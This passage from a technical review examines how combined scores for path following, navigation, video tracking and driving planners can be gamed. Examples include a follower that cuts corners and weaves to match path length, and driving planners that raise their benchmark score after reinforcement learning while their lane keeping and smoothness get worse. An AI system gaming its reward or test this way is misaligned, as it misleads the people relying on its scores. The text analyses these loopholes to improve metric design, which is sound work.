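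*Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (Lan, van Hooft and colleagues, 2020) uses a much stronger length term to train robots to walk in a given direction. Its fitness function starts with progress in that direction, reduces it for heading at an angle, and subtracts a penalty for ending up to one side. It then multiplies the result by the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path length. That ratio is 1 for a straight walk and 0.71 for a 45-degree zigzag, so the zigzag loses 29 percent of its score even if it gets just as far.

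Multiplying by the ratio can reward a winding path if the other factor is negative. In Lan and colleagues' formula, this can happen when a robot ends up far to one side. A more winding path then raises the score by making it less negative. The ratio also works only for a straight reference path. On a closed circuit, a robot that follows the path perfectly finishes where it started and gets a ratio of 0.

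All three of their robots learned to approach a target, but the spider-shaped one still wobbled when they built and tested it. They attribute the wobble to its body, whose midline runs over two of its limbs, so it can hardly go straight without zigzagging. Like the fixed-wing drone, it weaved for a physical reason that no path-length score could remove.

### Cutting corners and making up the distance

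A follower can get past both scores when the reference path turns. It can shorten its path by cutting a corner, then make up the distance with extra movement elsewhere, so that its total length still matches the reference. On a straight path, a follower that stays close to the reference can't save much distance to use elsewhere.

Suppose the target drives around a square circuit with 25 m sides at 1 m/s. The follower leaves each side 1 m before the corner and drives straight to a point 1 m past it. This replaces 2 m of travel with 1.41 m and saves 2.34 m over the four corners. If the follower also weaves at about 13 degrees on the straights, it travels an extra 2.34 m and its total is exactly 100 m:

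$$4\sqrt{2} + \frac{92}{\cos 12.8^\circ} = 5.66 + 94.34 = 100$$

The follower is up to 71 cm from the target at each corner, but so briefly that this adds only 2.8 cm to the mean error. If the weaving swings 2 cm to either side, the total mean error is 3.7 cm. This is well within the 10 cm limit on positional error, and the length ratio is exactly 1.

The length score even rewards the weaving. A follower that only cuts corners scores 0.972 for position and 0.977 for length, an average of 0.974. If it also weaves, the scores are 0.963 and 1, and the average rises to 0.981. The product rises too. The minimum falls slightly, because the position score is the lower of the two in both cases and weaving reduces it.

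Penalising only extra length removes this incentive, because the corner-cutter then gets a perfect length score without weaving. The position score still has to discourage the corner-cutting. Reporting the largest positional error alongside the mean would make the corner-cutting obvious.

A more direct fix is to compare lengths segment by segment, but the segments have to be short. If each segment runs from the middle of one side to the middle of the next, it contains one corner and 23 m of weaving, and its length still matches exactly. With 2 m segments, at least one segment at each corner has a length ratio of 0.87 or less.

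Measurement error matters more on shorter segments. If recorded positions are off by about 1 cm along the path, the errors at the two ends make a segment's length uncertain by about 1.4 cm. That is 0.7 percent of a 2 m segment and 7 percent of a 20 cm one. Tight limits on very short segments would reject good followers because of noise.

### Lag and driving backwards

A positional error measured to the nearest point of the path ignores lag and direction. Adding the length score doesn't help, because a follower that drives the whole square circuit backwards also travels exactly 100 m. Some published navigation scores also ignore the order of points.

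A time-aware distance, which compares positions at the same moment, catches both problems. However, it needs synchronized clocks and can be too strict. If a delivery robot stops for two seconds to let someone pass, then continues at the planned speed, it has a 2 m error on every straight for the rest of its run.

A compromise is to measure error from the nearest position the target has had in the last second. On a straight, a follower two seconds behind would then have an error of 1 m, and a follower half a second behind would have none. However, the designer has to choose the length of this window, and an optimiser can produce a follower that lags by the full length without penalty.

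### The wrong speed

Even with synchronised clocks, both scores can miss a follower that moves at the wrong speed. The stop-and-go follower described earlier, which alternates between 2 m/s and a standstill, passes both even though it would give a passenger a terrible ride.

Adding velocity error to the score would catch this follower, because its velocity is always wrong by 1 m/s.

In *Learning to Control Highly Accelerated Ballistic Movements on Muscular Robots*, Büchler, Calandra and Peters (2019) combined position and velocity errors in a weighted sum to tune a robot arm driven by air-powered muscles. Their automatic method reduced the positional error of the four joints by 39 to 82 percent compared with two hours of tuning by an expert. We can't tell from this comparison how much the velocity term helped, because the search method changed too.

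Büchler and colleagues note that perfect tracking would make both errors zero, but their controller couldn't track perfectly, so it had to trade one against the other. For example, a follower that has fallen 1 m behind has to go faster than the target to catch up, which adds velocity error. If the weight on velocity is too high, the follower may score better by staying behind.

Velocity is also sensitive to noise. If each recorded position is off by about 1 cm, velocities calculated from readings 0.1 seconds apart are off by about 14 cm/s in each direction. With readings 0.01 seconds apart, the error is 1.4 m/s, more than the target's speed. The evaluator can smooth the readings, but smoothing also hides fast jitter.

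Velocity can't replace position either. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose reward includes the velocity of the robot's base and the positions of its body parts relative to that base. In the main experiments, the researchers turned off the reward for the base's absolute position. A robot trained this way could copy a dance well while drifting across the floor. If its velocity were off by a steady 1 cm/s, it would be a metre out of place after 100 seconds.

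### Motion between readings

Any of these scores can miss movement that happens between readings, as when a logger records the 10 cm zigzag only where it crosses the target's line. Luo and colleagues estimated path length from positions recorded five times a second, which is exactly as often as that zigzag crosses the line. (Their own robots needed to average only about 7 cm/s to reach two targets in the time allowed, so they were probably too slow for a zigzag like this.)

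Recording at random intervals prevents a follower from timing its movements to match the logger, but it makes the measured length vary from run to run. Recording more often is the other obvious fix, but it lets noise inflate the measured length. With independent errors of 1 cm, a reading every 10 cm of travel overstates the length by 1 or 2 percent, while a reading every centimetre roughly doubles it.

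### Harm that neither score measures

A follower can match the target's path and timing perfectly and still hit a person who has stepped onto the path. Its position and length scores would be perfect, and so would a velocity score. The pair of agents that tracked accurately but broke the force limits on the egg would also score very well on tracking alone.

The designer has to score such harm separately. *MimicAll* includes a term for collisions between parts of the robot's own body. In a weighted sum, though, better tracking can offset a collision. If a collision subtracts 0.05 from the total and tracking has a weight of 1, raising the tracking score from 0.90 to 0.96 more than offsets one collision.

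A gate avoids that trade by setting the whole score to 0 after a collision, and driving benchmarks often use one. But a simple gate gives a light touch and a serious crash the same score, so once a collision is unavoidable, the follower gains nothing by braking. Rare events are also hard to learn from. *GraphAllocBench* reports that objectives with infrequent rewards are difficult to optimise alongside others, and a robot that seldom meets obstacles in training gets little practice at avoiding them.

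## What happened when navigation and video-tracking benchmarks paired their scores?

Researchers in robot navigation and video tracking found that their standard scores rewarded only part of the task, so they replaced them with scores that combine two measures. The new scores generally ranked systems more sensibly, and agents trained on them followed their routes more closely, but some of these scores had new loopholes.

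### Reaching the goal without wandering

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written instructions such as "go up the stairs and into the bathroom" through a simulated building. The best-known dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), has 7,189 routes in 90 environments, according to *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025).

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent stops near the goal, usually within 3 m. It ignores distance, so an agent could search every room on the way. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) instead:

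$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(\ell_i, L_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L_i$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and $\ell_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores $L_i/\ell_i$. An agent that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

An agent that takes the shortest route half the time and fails the other half also gets 0.5. Anderson and colleagues encourage researchers to report other measures alongside SPL, such as the final distance from the goal, the number of collisions and the energy used.

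SPL also doesn't account for anything an agent does while staying in place. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that turning in place doesn't lower the score, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing doesn't either. The second paper also argues that SPL encourages tight turns around obstacles, even when a wider curve would be quicker for the robot.

SPL has a bigger problem when the agent is supposed to follow a particular route. Suppose the instructions lead along three sides of a square hall, each 10 m long. The route is 30 m long but ends only 10 m from its start. An agent that ignores the instructions and goes straight to the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1, while an agent that follows them exactly gets 0.33.

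### Closeness multiplied by length

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, proposed a score for this case, Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS). The first part, path coverage, measures how close the agent came to each marked point on the reference route. If $d(r,P)$ is the distance from point $r$ to the nearest point of the agent's path, and there are $|R|$ marked points, then

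$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} e^{-d(r,P)/d_{\text{th}}}$$

The constant $d_{\text{th}}$ is the success threshold, here 3 m. A point the agent passes through counts as 1, and a point it misses by 3 m counts as 0.37.

The second part compares the agent's path length $\ell$ with the length $E$ that its coverage would justify. An agent that covers half the route, for example, should have travelled half its length $L$:

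$$\text{CLS} = \text{PC}\times\frac{E}{E + |E-\ell|} \qquad \text{where } E = \text{PC}\times L$$

If the agent travels at least the expected distance, the score simplifies to coverage squared, divided by the length ratio. Poor coverage therefore counts twice, and extra distance lowers the score in proportion.

The table gives the scores for four agents in the square hall, with a marked point every metre. The wandering agent follows the route but weaves at 45 degrees, 10 cm to either side. The unrelated agent goes 30 m directly away from the goal.

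| Agent | Distance | Coverage | CLS | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Wandering | 42.4 m | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated | 30 m | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 10 m | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

CLS puts the accurate agent first and the wandering one second, which is the order a designer would want. SPL puts the shortcut first.

CLS doesn't remove the incentive to make up for cut corners with extra distance. The corner-cutting follower from the previous section would get a CLS of about 0.977 on its square circuit, with a marked point every metre. It could raise this to about 0.99 by adding 1.5 m of very narrow weaving, because its path is slightly shorter than the length the formula calculates from its coverage.

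### Training agents to follow the route

R2R was a poor test of the new score because all its reference routes are the shortest way to the goal. An agent that aims only to reach the goal will often follow the right route by accident. Jain and colleagues therefore built a dataset called Room-for-Room (R4R) by joining pairs of R2R routes into longer, more winding ones. Its reference routes average about 20 m, although the goal is typically only 10 m from the start.

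They trained two versions of the same agent with reinforcement learning, after a first phase in which it imitated example routes. One version earned reward for each step towards the goal and a bonus for stopping within 3 m of it. The other earned nothing until the end, when it received the same bonus plus its CLS. The results in buildings that the agents had not seen during training were:

| Agent | Distance | Success | SPL | CLS |
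|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 23.6 m | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% |
| Rewarded for the goal | 32.5 m | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Rewarded for the goal and the route | 28.5 m | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% |

The route reward raised CLS by 14 points and lowered success by 2.5 points. A researcher who looked only at success or SPL would have preferred the agent trained on the goal alone, even though its CLS was lower than that of an agent taking random steps.

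Rewarding an agent for CLS should raise its CLS, so a better test is whether the agent paid more attention to its instructions. Jain and colleagues tested this by cutting the instructions to their last five tokens (roughly, words). The goal-rewarded agent's CLS stayed at 20.4 percent, so it had apparently been making little use of the rest of the instructions. The route-rewarded agent's fell from 34.6 to 25.3 percent.

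On the original R2R routes, the two agents' CLS scores were much closer, at 47.4 and 50.9 percent. This result supports the explanation that the goal reward is enough when the reference route is also the best way to the goal.

The two rewards also differed in their timing, so we can't be sure that the whole gain came from scoring the route. Jain and colleagues tried giving credit for CLS at every step and noticed no difference, but they don't report results for an agent that earned only the goal bonus at the end.

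### Visiting the right places in the wrong order

CLS ignores the order in which an agent visits the points on its route. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must fetch a newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If the robot goes round the loop in the wrong direction, it reaches the bedroom before it has the newspaper, but its coverage and path length are still perfect, so its CLS is 1.

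Their remedy uses dynamic time warping, an older technique from fields such as speech processing. It matches the points of two paths in order. The first points must match, the last points must match, and the matching can never go backwards, but one point may match several points on the other path. The algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total distance, DTW, and the normalised score is

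$$\text{nDTW} = e^{-\text{DTW}/(|R|\,d_{\text{th}})}$$

For example, suppose the reference route follows a triangle with 10 m sides from A to B to C and back to A. An agent that goes from A to C to B and back to A matches the route at the start and finish, but any ordered matching must include at least two pairs of points that are 10 m apart. The smallest total distance is therefore 20 m over four reference points, so nDTW is $e^{-20/12}$, or 0.19.

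The flexible matching also does not penalise the delivery robot for its two-second stop, because all the positions recorded during the stop can match the same point on the route.

But nDTW has no length term. If we record both paths every 10 cm along the route, the wandering agent in the square hall gets an nDTW of 0.98, compared with about 0.7 under CLS. This hardly matters in R2R, because agents jump between fixed points and can't weave. It could matter in newer simulators such as the one described in *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), where robots move continuously and must obey physics. A designer who uses nDTW there would still need to check the length ratio.

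The spacing of the recorded points also affects nDTW. Ilharco and colleagues describe the metric as insensitive to the density of points, but that holds only if both paths have the same density. Suppose a straight 10 m route has a marked point every metre, and a logger records the agent every 10 cm. Each extra position adds its distance from the nearest marked point to the total error, so an agent that follows the route perfectly scores only 0.47.

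### Whether people agree, and whether training improves

Ilharco and colleagues tested the scores against human judgement. Nine people looked at 505 sets of five randomly generated paths, with the paths in each set drawn over the same reference path. They ranked the five paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow the reference.

In 265 of the sets, the researchers compared nDTW with scores that don't require success. nDTW matched the human ranking better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46, with ties in the rest. It matched the ranking better than the final distance from the goal in 254 sets and worse in 9. The researchers used the other 240 sets to test SDTW, which is nDTW multiplied by success. SDTW matched the human ranking better than SPL in 219 sets and worse in 17.

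These results strongly support scoring the whole route, with CLS as the next-best metric. However, the raters were judging lines on a random grid. They might have had different priorities if the paths had gone through a real building with stairs and people.

Ilharco and colleagues also used nDTW as a training reward. On R4R, this raised nDTW from 26.9 to 30.4 percent and CLS from 33.4 to 35.4 percent, while success barely changed (28.7 and 28.5 percent). The CLS gain is much smaller than Jain and colleagues' 14 points, mainly because the comparison agent was better. That agent, which was rewarded for reaching the goal, had a CLS of 33.4 percent, close to the 34.6 percent that Jain and colleagues achieved by rewarding the route.

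The two teams shared several members and used similar settings, but Ilharco and colleagues wrote their own implementation. Their goal reward also subtracted a point when the agent stopped in the wrong place, which may have discouraged long searches. Rewarding the route helped in both experiments, but how much it helped depended on other details of the training.

### What navigation benchmarks use now

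Researchers have not settled on one score. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) uses success and SPL throughout, and adds CLS for R4R and both nDTW and SDTW for RxR, another route-following dataset. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* reports both CLS and SPL on R2R. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric because it covers success and efficiency.

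Success weighted by path length (SPL) is a reasonable choice when the instructions describe the shortest route or when only the destination matters. But if an agent has to avoid a dangerous room, SPL could give a higher score to a shorter path that goes through it.

The 2026 survey also includes the oracle success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent comes within the threshold of the goal at any time. An agent that swept through the whole building would score very well. The survey uses this rate for diagnosis, because a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success suggests the agent has trouble knowing when to stop. Anderson and colleagues recommend against using it to decide success, and require the agent to signal that it has finished.

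### Finding people and keeping track of who they are

In video tracking, a program follows objects through footage instead of moving itself. A multi-object tracker draws a box around each person in each frame and gives each person an identity number. It has to be good at both detecting people and keeping each person's number the same throughout the video.

The standard score for many years was Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA), which adds up three kinds of error:

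$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{number of true detections}}$$

The number of true detections is how many boxes a perfect tracker would draw. An identity switch happens when a tracker changes the ID number it gave a person, and it counts only once, however long the wrong number lasts.

For example, suppose two people are on screen for 100 frames, so there are 200 true detections. One tracker finds both people in every frame but swaps their identities halfway through, which counts as two switches and gives it a MOTA of 0.99. Another tracker keeps both identities right but misses one of the people in three frames, which gives it 0.985. The first tracker scores higher, although half of its output has the wrong identities.

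Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) reported in *HOTA* that, among the ten best trackers on MOT17, a widely used benchmark of street scenes, detection errors outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average. Across 175 trackers, MOTA calculated without identity switches explained more than 99 percent of the variation in full MOTA, so in practice the combined score measured almost only detection.

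MOTA also doesn't penalise a tracker for merging two people into one identity, although it does penalise splitting one person into two. If one person appears only in the first frame and another only in the second, a tracker that gives both the same identity gets a perfect score of 1. Luiten and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a tracker's score by deliberately merging tracks, though they don't report anyone doing so.

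They do report gaming of another score, Track-mAP, which lets a tracker submit many possible tracks with different levels of confidence. Adding low-confidence guesses increases the chance that one matches. In a 2019 competition entry, Luiten and two co-authors copied each track under every other object class to take advantage of this. Once some developers do this, others have to do the same to compete.

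### A balanced score for identity and detection

Luiten and colleagues' alternative, Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA), is the geometric mean of a detection score and an identity score:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA}\times\text{AssA}}$$

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false detections. For AssA, the evaluator compares two tracks for each correct detection: the person's true track and the track the program assigned. The score is the number of detections the two tracks share, divided by the number that belong to either. AssA is the average of these scores over all correct detections. The final HOTA score is also averaged over 19 thresholds for how much the boxes must overlap.

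In the two-person example, the tracker that swaps identities has perfect detection, but each true track shares only 50 detections with its assigned track, out of the 150 that appear in either. AssA is therefore one third and HOTA is 0.58. The tracker that misses three detections has a HOTA of 0.985, so the ranking reverses.

This is the product rule from the previous section, with a square root that leaves the order unchanged at any one level of strictness.

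The new score, HOTA, changed the rankings considerably. The tracker SAS_MOT17, which concentrates on identities, was 31st of 37 under MOTA and fifth under HOTA. JBNOT, which concentrates on detection, fell from fourth to twelfth. A third score, IDF1, ranked SAS_MOT17 third and JBNOT seventeenth. IDF1 favors identity over detection, the opposite of MOTA's bias, and can even fall when a tracker makes additional correct detections.

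Luiten and colleagues then asked 230 people to compare pairs of six-second clips for which two of the scores ranked the trackers in opposite order. When people preferred one clip, they chose the one with the higher HOTA over the one with the higher MOTA 62 percent of the time, and over the one with the higher IDF1 72 percent of the time. Among researchers who work on multi-object tracking, the figures were 79 and 86 percent.

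The way the researchers displayed the tracks could have influenced this result. The clips included coloured trails of each person's past positions, which make identity errors much easier to notice. The researchers consider the display balanced because viewers sided with MOTA and IDF1 about equally often, but that shows balance only if the two scores are about equally good.

HOTA doesn't penalise a tracker for breaking a track into many short pieces as long as the overall match is equally good, and Luiten and colleagues offer a separate version for users who care about this. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of the field, describes HOTA's ability to separate different kinds of error as a key strength. A developer can look at DetA and AssA to find out why a tracker did badly.

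### Trackers that don't really track

In *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited* (2015), Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan studied the simpler problem of following one object. They ran 16 trackers on 25 videos, calculated 16 measures and checked which ones gave similar results. Three measures based on distance from the target's centre were practically interchangeable, so reporting all three would add almost nothing.

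Accuracy and robustness, a pair of measures recommended for video tracking, were only weakly related. Accuracy is the average overlap between the tracker's box and the true one. Robustness is the number of times the tracker loses the target completely. After each loss, the evaluator restarts the tracker on the target.

To show what each measure rewards, Čehovin and colleagues invented four "theoretical trackers" with very simple behaviour:

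| Theoretical tracker | Accuracy | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the whole image | Low unless the target fills the image | None |
| Always reports the starting position | Depends on how far the target moves | Many if the target moves |
| Tracks for one frame, then reports failure | High | Extremely many |
| Always knows the centre but never changes the box size | High unless the target changes size | None |

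The first tracker has perfect robustness without using the video. The third has high accuracy because the evaluator keeps putting it back on the target. Neither scores well on both measures.

These trackers also help to interpret real ones. On a plot of accuracy against robustness, a real tracker called FOF was close to the one that reports the whole image. Čehovin and colleagues suspected that FOF avoided failures by covering much of the frame with its box. Another tracker, TLD, was accurate but failed so often that its accuracy may have come from the restarts. They note that the failures were partly by design, since TLD doesn't report a position when it is unsure.

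Čehovin and colleagues advise against merging the two measures into one number early in an evaluation. Their main example is an existing score called CoTPS, for which lower is better. If $\lambda$ is the share of frames in which the tracker has lost the target, and $\phi$ is its average overlap in the other frames, they show that

$$\text{CoTPS} = (1-\lambda)(1-\phi) + \lambda^2$$

They object that very different trackers can get the same result. A more serious flaw in the formula is that a tracker can improve its score by losing the target. A theoretical tracker with 50 percent overlap in every frame has a CoTPS of 0.5. If it loses the target completely in a quarter of the frames and keeps the same overlap in the rest, its CoTPS improves to 0.44, because the failures remove a quarter of the overlap penalty but add only $0.25^2$.

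The Visual Object Tracking challenges adopted accuracy and robustness as their main evaluation measures in 2013 and 2014. According to *Beyond standard benchmarks* (2016), the challenge had added a single figure by 2016, the expected average overlap on a typical short video without restarts, but kept the separate measures available.

Testing a random agent can show that a navigation score is flawed in the same way. Ilharco and colleagues tested a score called success weighted by edit distance, which counts how many moves must change to turn the agent's path into the reference path. On R4R, random steps scored 16.5 percent, while the agents trained on the goal and on the route scored 9.6 and 9.4 percent. These results give designers good reason not to use the score as a training reward.

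## What happens when driving systems are trained against a combined score?

Self-driving researchers also moved from a single distance to a combined score, and many developers then trained their systems on it. Most of these systems scored higher, and some drove better in a separate simulator. But several also planned more erratic paths, and three of them did worse than before this training when the simulator moved the car in a different way.

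### Distance from the human path

A driving planner is a program that uses camera images and the car's current motion to output a path for the next few seconds. A common score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the positions a human driver reached at the same moments. This is positional error with a recorded human drive as the reference trajectory.

Displacement error is easy to measure because it needs only recordings. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the plan never moves a car. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan. The planner then gets new images from wherever the car ends up and plans again, so small mistakes can grow.

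A low displacement error doesn't guarantee good driving. A plan that stays within 30 cm of the human's path could still clip a parked car. A plan that brakes safely but earlier than the human did could have an error of several metres.

*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, cites studies going back to Codevilla and colleagues (2018) as evidence that displacement error does not correlate with closed-loop driving performance. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes, a popular dataset, with a small network that used the car's own motion and no cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found similar results. About 75 percent of nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, so a planner can get a low displacement error by assuming the car will keep moving as before. Dauner and colleagues (2023) reported that the top open-loop entry in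 a planning competition did poorly in closed-loop tests.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven newer systems. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest driving score, 65.9. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

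Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, had a much larger sample of 83 planners and also found almost no correlation.

### The PDM Score, step by step

NAVSIM replaced displacement error with the PDM Score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. The planner sees a real scene once and outputs a four-second path. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The benchmark rates the resulting drive on five subscores between 0 and 1:

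| Subscore | How it works | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | gate |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 | gate |
| Ego progress (EP) | progress along the route, divided by an estimate of the most that is safely possible | weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading, otherwise 1 | weight 5 |
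| Comfort (C) | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds set limits, otherwise 1 | weight 2 |

The two gates multiply a weighted average of the other three:

$$\text{PDM Score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Suppose a car makes 80 percent of the possible progress, keeps a safe distance and drives smoothly. Its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A car that makes 90 percent of the progress but follows too closely gets (4.5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.54. If a car makes 80 percent of the progress but hits a parked van, it also gets no points for time to collision, and the gate halves its remaining score to 0.25. A car that leaves the road gets 0.

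A car that never moves scores 7/12, or 0.58, which is more than a car that follows too closely, so progress is important in training. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner on the safety terms alone and got 72.0 out of 100 on an extended version of the score. Adding progress to the reward raised this to 82.4.

Researchers usually multiply the PDM Score by 100 and average it over thousands of scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to subscores that are already averages. For the planner TransFuser, this gives 80.1 instead of the actual 84.0. A scene that fails a gate also gets zero progress, so the calculation penalises the failure twice.

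The new score made it much harder to do well without cameras. *NAVSIM* also dropped the easiest scenes, which cut the score of a car that holds its speed and heading from 79 to 22. On the remaining scenes, a network that used only the car's own motion and a navigation command scored 65.6, compared with about 84 for the best planners with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers.

The PDM Score also predicts closed-loop driving performance far better than displacement error does. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop results was 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety subscores and ranked third on the PDM Score but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to SafeDrive's caution, because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving more heavily than the PDM Score does.

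### What version 2 added

The first version ignored traffic lights and gave no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. It also tested each planner only from positions that a human driver had reached, so it couldn't show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

Cao and colleagues' extended score adds two more gates, for driving direction and traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping to the weighted average and splits comfort into two parts. History comfort includes the car's motion just before the plan starts, while extended comfort compares successive plans and penalises a planner if they differ too much. The score doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed the same one, for example by briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real failures, since people don't always drive safely.

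They also added a second stage. Before the test, they reconstruct each scene in 3D and render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions, up to 2 m to either side of where the human ended up. The planner must make a new plan from each of these positions. The benchmark gives the most weight to positions near where the first plan would have taken the car, then multiplies the results of the two stages. In a test with a reduced version of the score, adding the second stage raised the score's correlation with closed-loop driving from 0.83 to 0.89.

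These correlations compare planners that already existed. They don't show whether the score remains reliable when developers train on it.

### From copying people to optimising the score

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with published planners that exist in two versions. The first version learned by imitating human drivers. For four of the pairs below, the second came from further training with reinforcement learning. DiffusionDrive is a looser comparison because its second version was a wider upgrade.

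The table shows how the results changed on NAVSIM's main test set of about 12,000 scenes. Heading jitter is the total amount, in radians, by which the planned turns change from one half-second to the next. It is close to zero for a steady curve and high for a zigzag.

| Planner | PDM Score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
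| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five planners scored higher, but four got worse at keeping to their lane, which the original PDM Score doesn't measure, and heading jitter more than doubled in three. NoRD improved on every measure, so optimising the score doesn't always make the unmeasured behaviour worse. It also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

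Zhu and colleagues checked each change by resampling the scenes, and again by resampling whole drives, because scenes from the same drive tend to be alike. They also corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Every change in the table passed except Qwen-Drive's small drop in driving direction. However, they had only one trained copy of each version, so the statistics don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

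### Where the score stopped measuring driving

Zhu and colleagues isolated driving direction by building 42 pairs of paths that matched on every scored property. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic direction. The average PDM Scores of the two groups differed by 0.002 points out of 100. If driving direction had been a gate, as it is in version 2, the wrong-way paths would have scored about 80 points lower.

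The formula includes comfort, but planners failed it in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, so it rarely affects the ranking. On a harder set of 450 scenes, the researchers examined 800 candidate paths per scene from the second version of DiffusionDrive. In 274 of these scenes, several candidates tied for the best PDM Score, and heading jitter within the tied groups ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians.

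A finer comfort score would not solve this by itself. When the researchers replaced the pass mark with three continuous versions, the newer DiffusionDrive kept 65 to 98 percent of its advantage over the older one. All three versions still measured the car's simulated motion, after the controller had smoothed out much of the planned jitter. After reinforcement learning, the small ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car's motion.

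The jitter didn't seem to improve the planner's score. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's planned positions removed 70 to 74 percent of it and changed the PDM Score by less than one point. As with the simulated humanoid, the score probably did little to remove the jitter once training no longer kept the plans close to human ones.

Even the progress subscore can rise without the planner getting further along the road. NoRD's rose by 9 points after reinforcement learning, although its planned paths became 66 cm shorter on average. A scene that fails either of the two gates counts as zero progress, and NoRD passed both in 92.3 percent of scenes, up from 81.7 percent. Its progress in the scenes it passed hardly changed, so the higher subscore came mostly from passing more scenes, which was a real safety improvement.

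On the same 450 scenes, both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive gained 6 to 11 points on the original score, but their combined scores on the two-stage version 2 test changed by less than a point, with intervals that included zero. Their extended comfort fell by 44 to 56 points on the original scenes. Because extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16, that drop alone could have lowered each planner's score by 5 to 7 points. The planners also worked from reconstructed images in this test, so the score's new components may not explain the whole difference. NoRD, by contrast, gained 7.9 points.

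### The gain can depend on the controller

The researchers then let the planners drive in closed loop, with a new plan every half-second for four seconds. They ran each planner twice on the same 288 scenes, once with the usual simulated controller steering the car along the plan and once in "playback", where the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The table shows how many points the optimised version gained over the original. TOAD's optimisation was a search for higher-scoring paths during driving, with no further training.

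| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

Under playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 after reinforcement learning. With the controller, it fell from 66 to 27.

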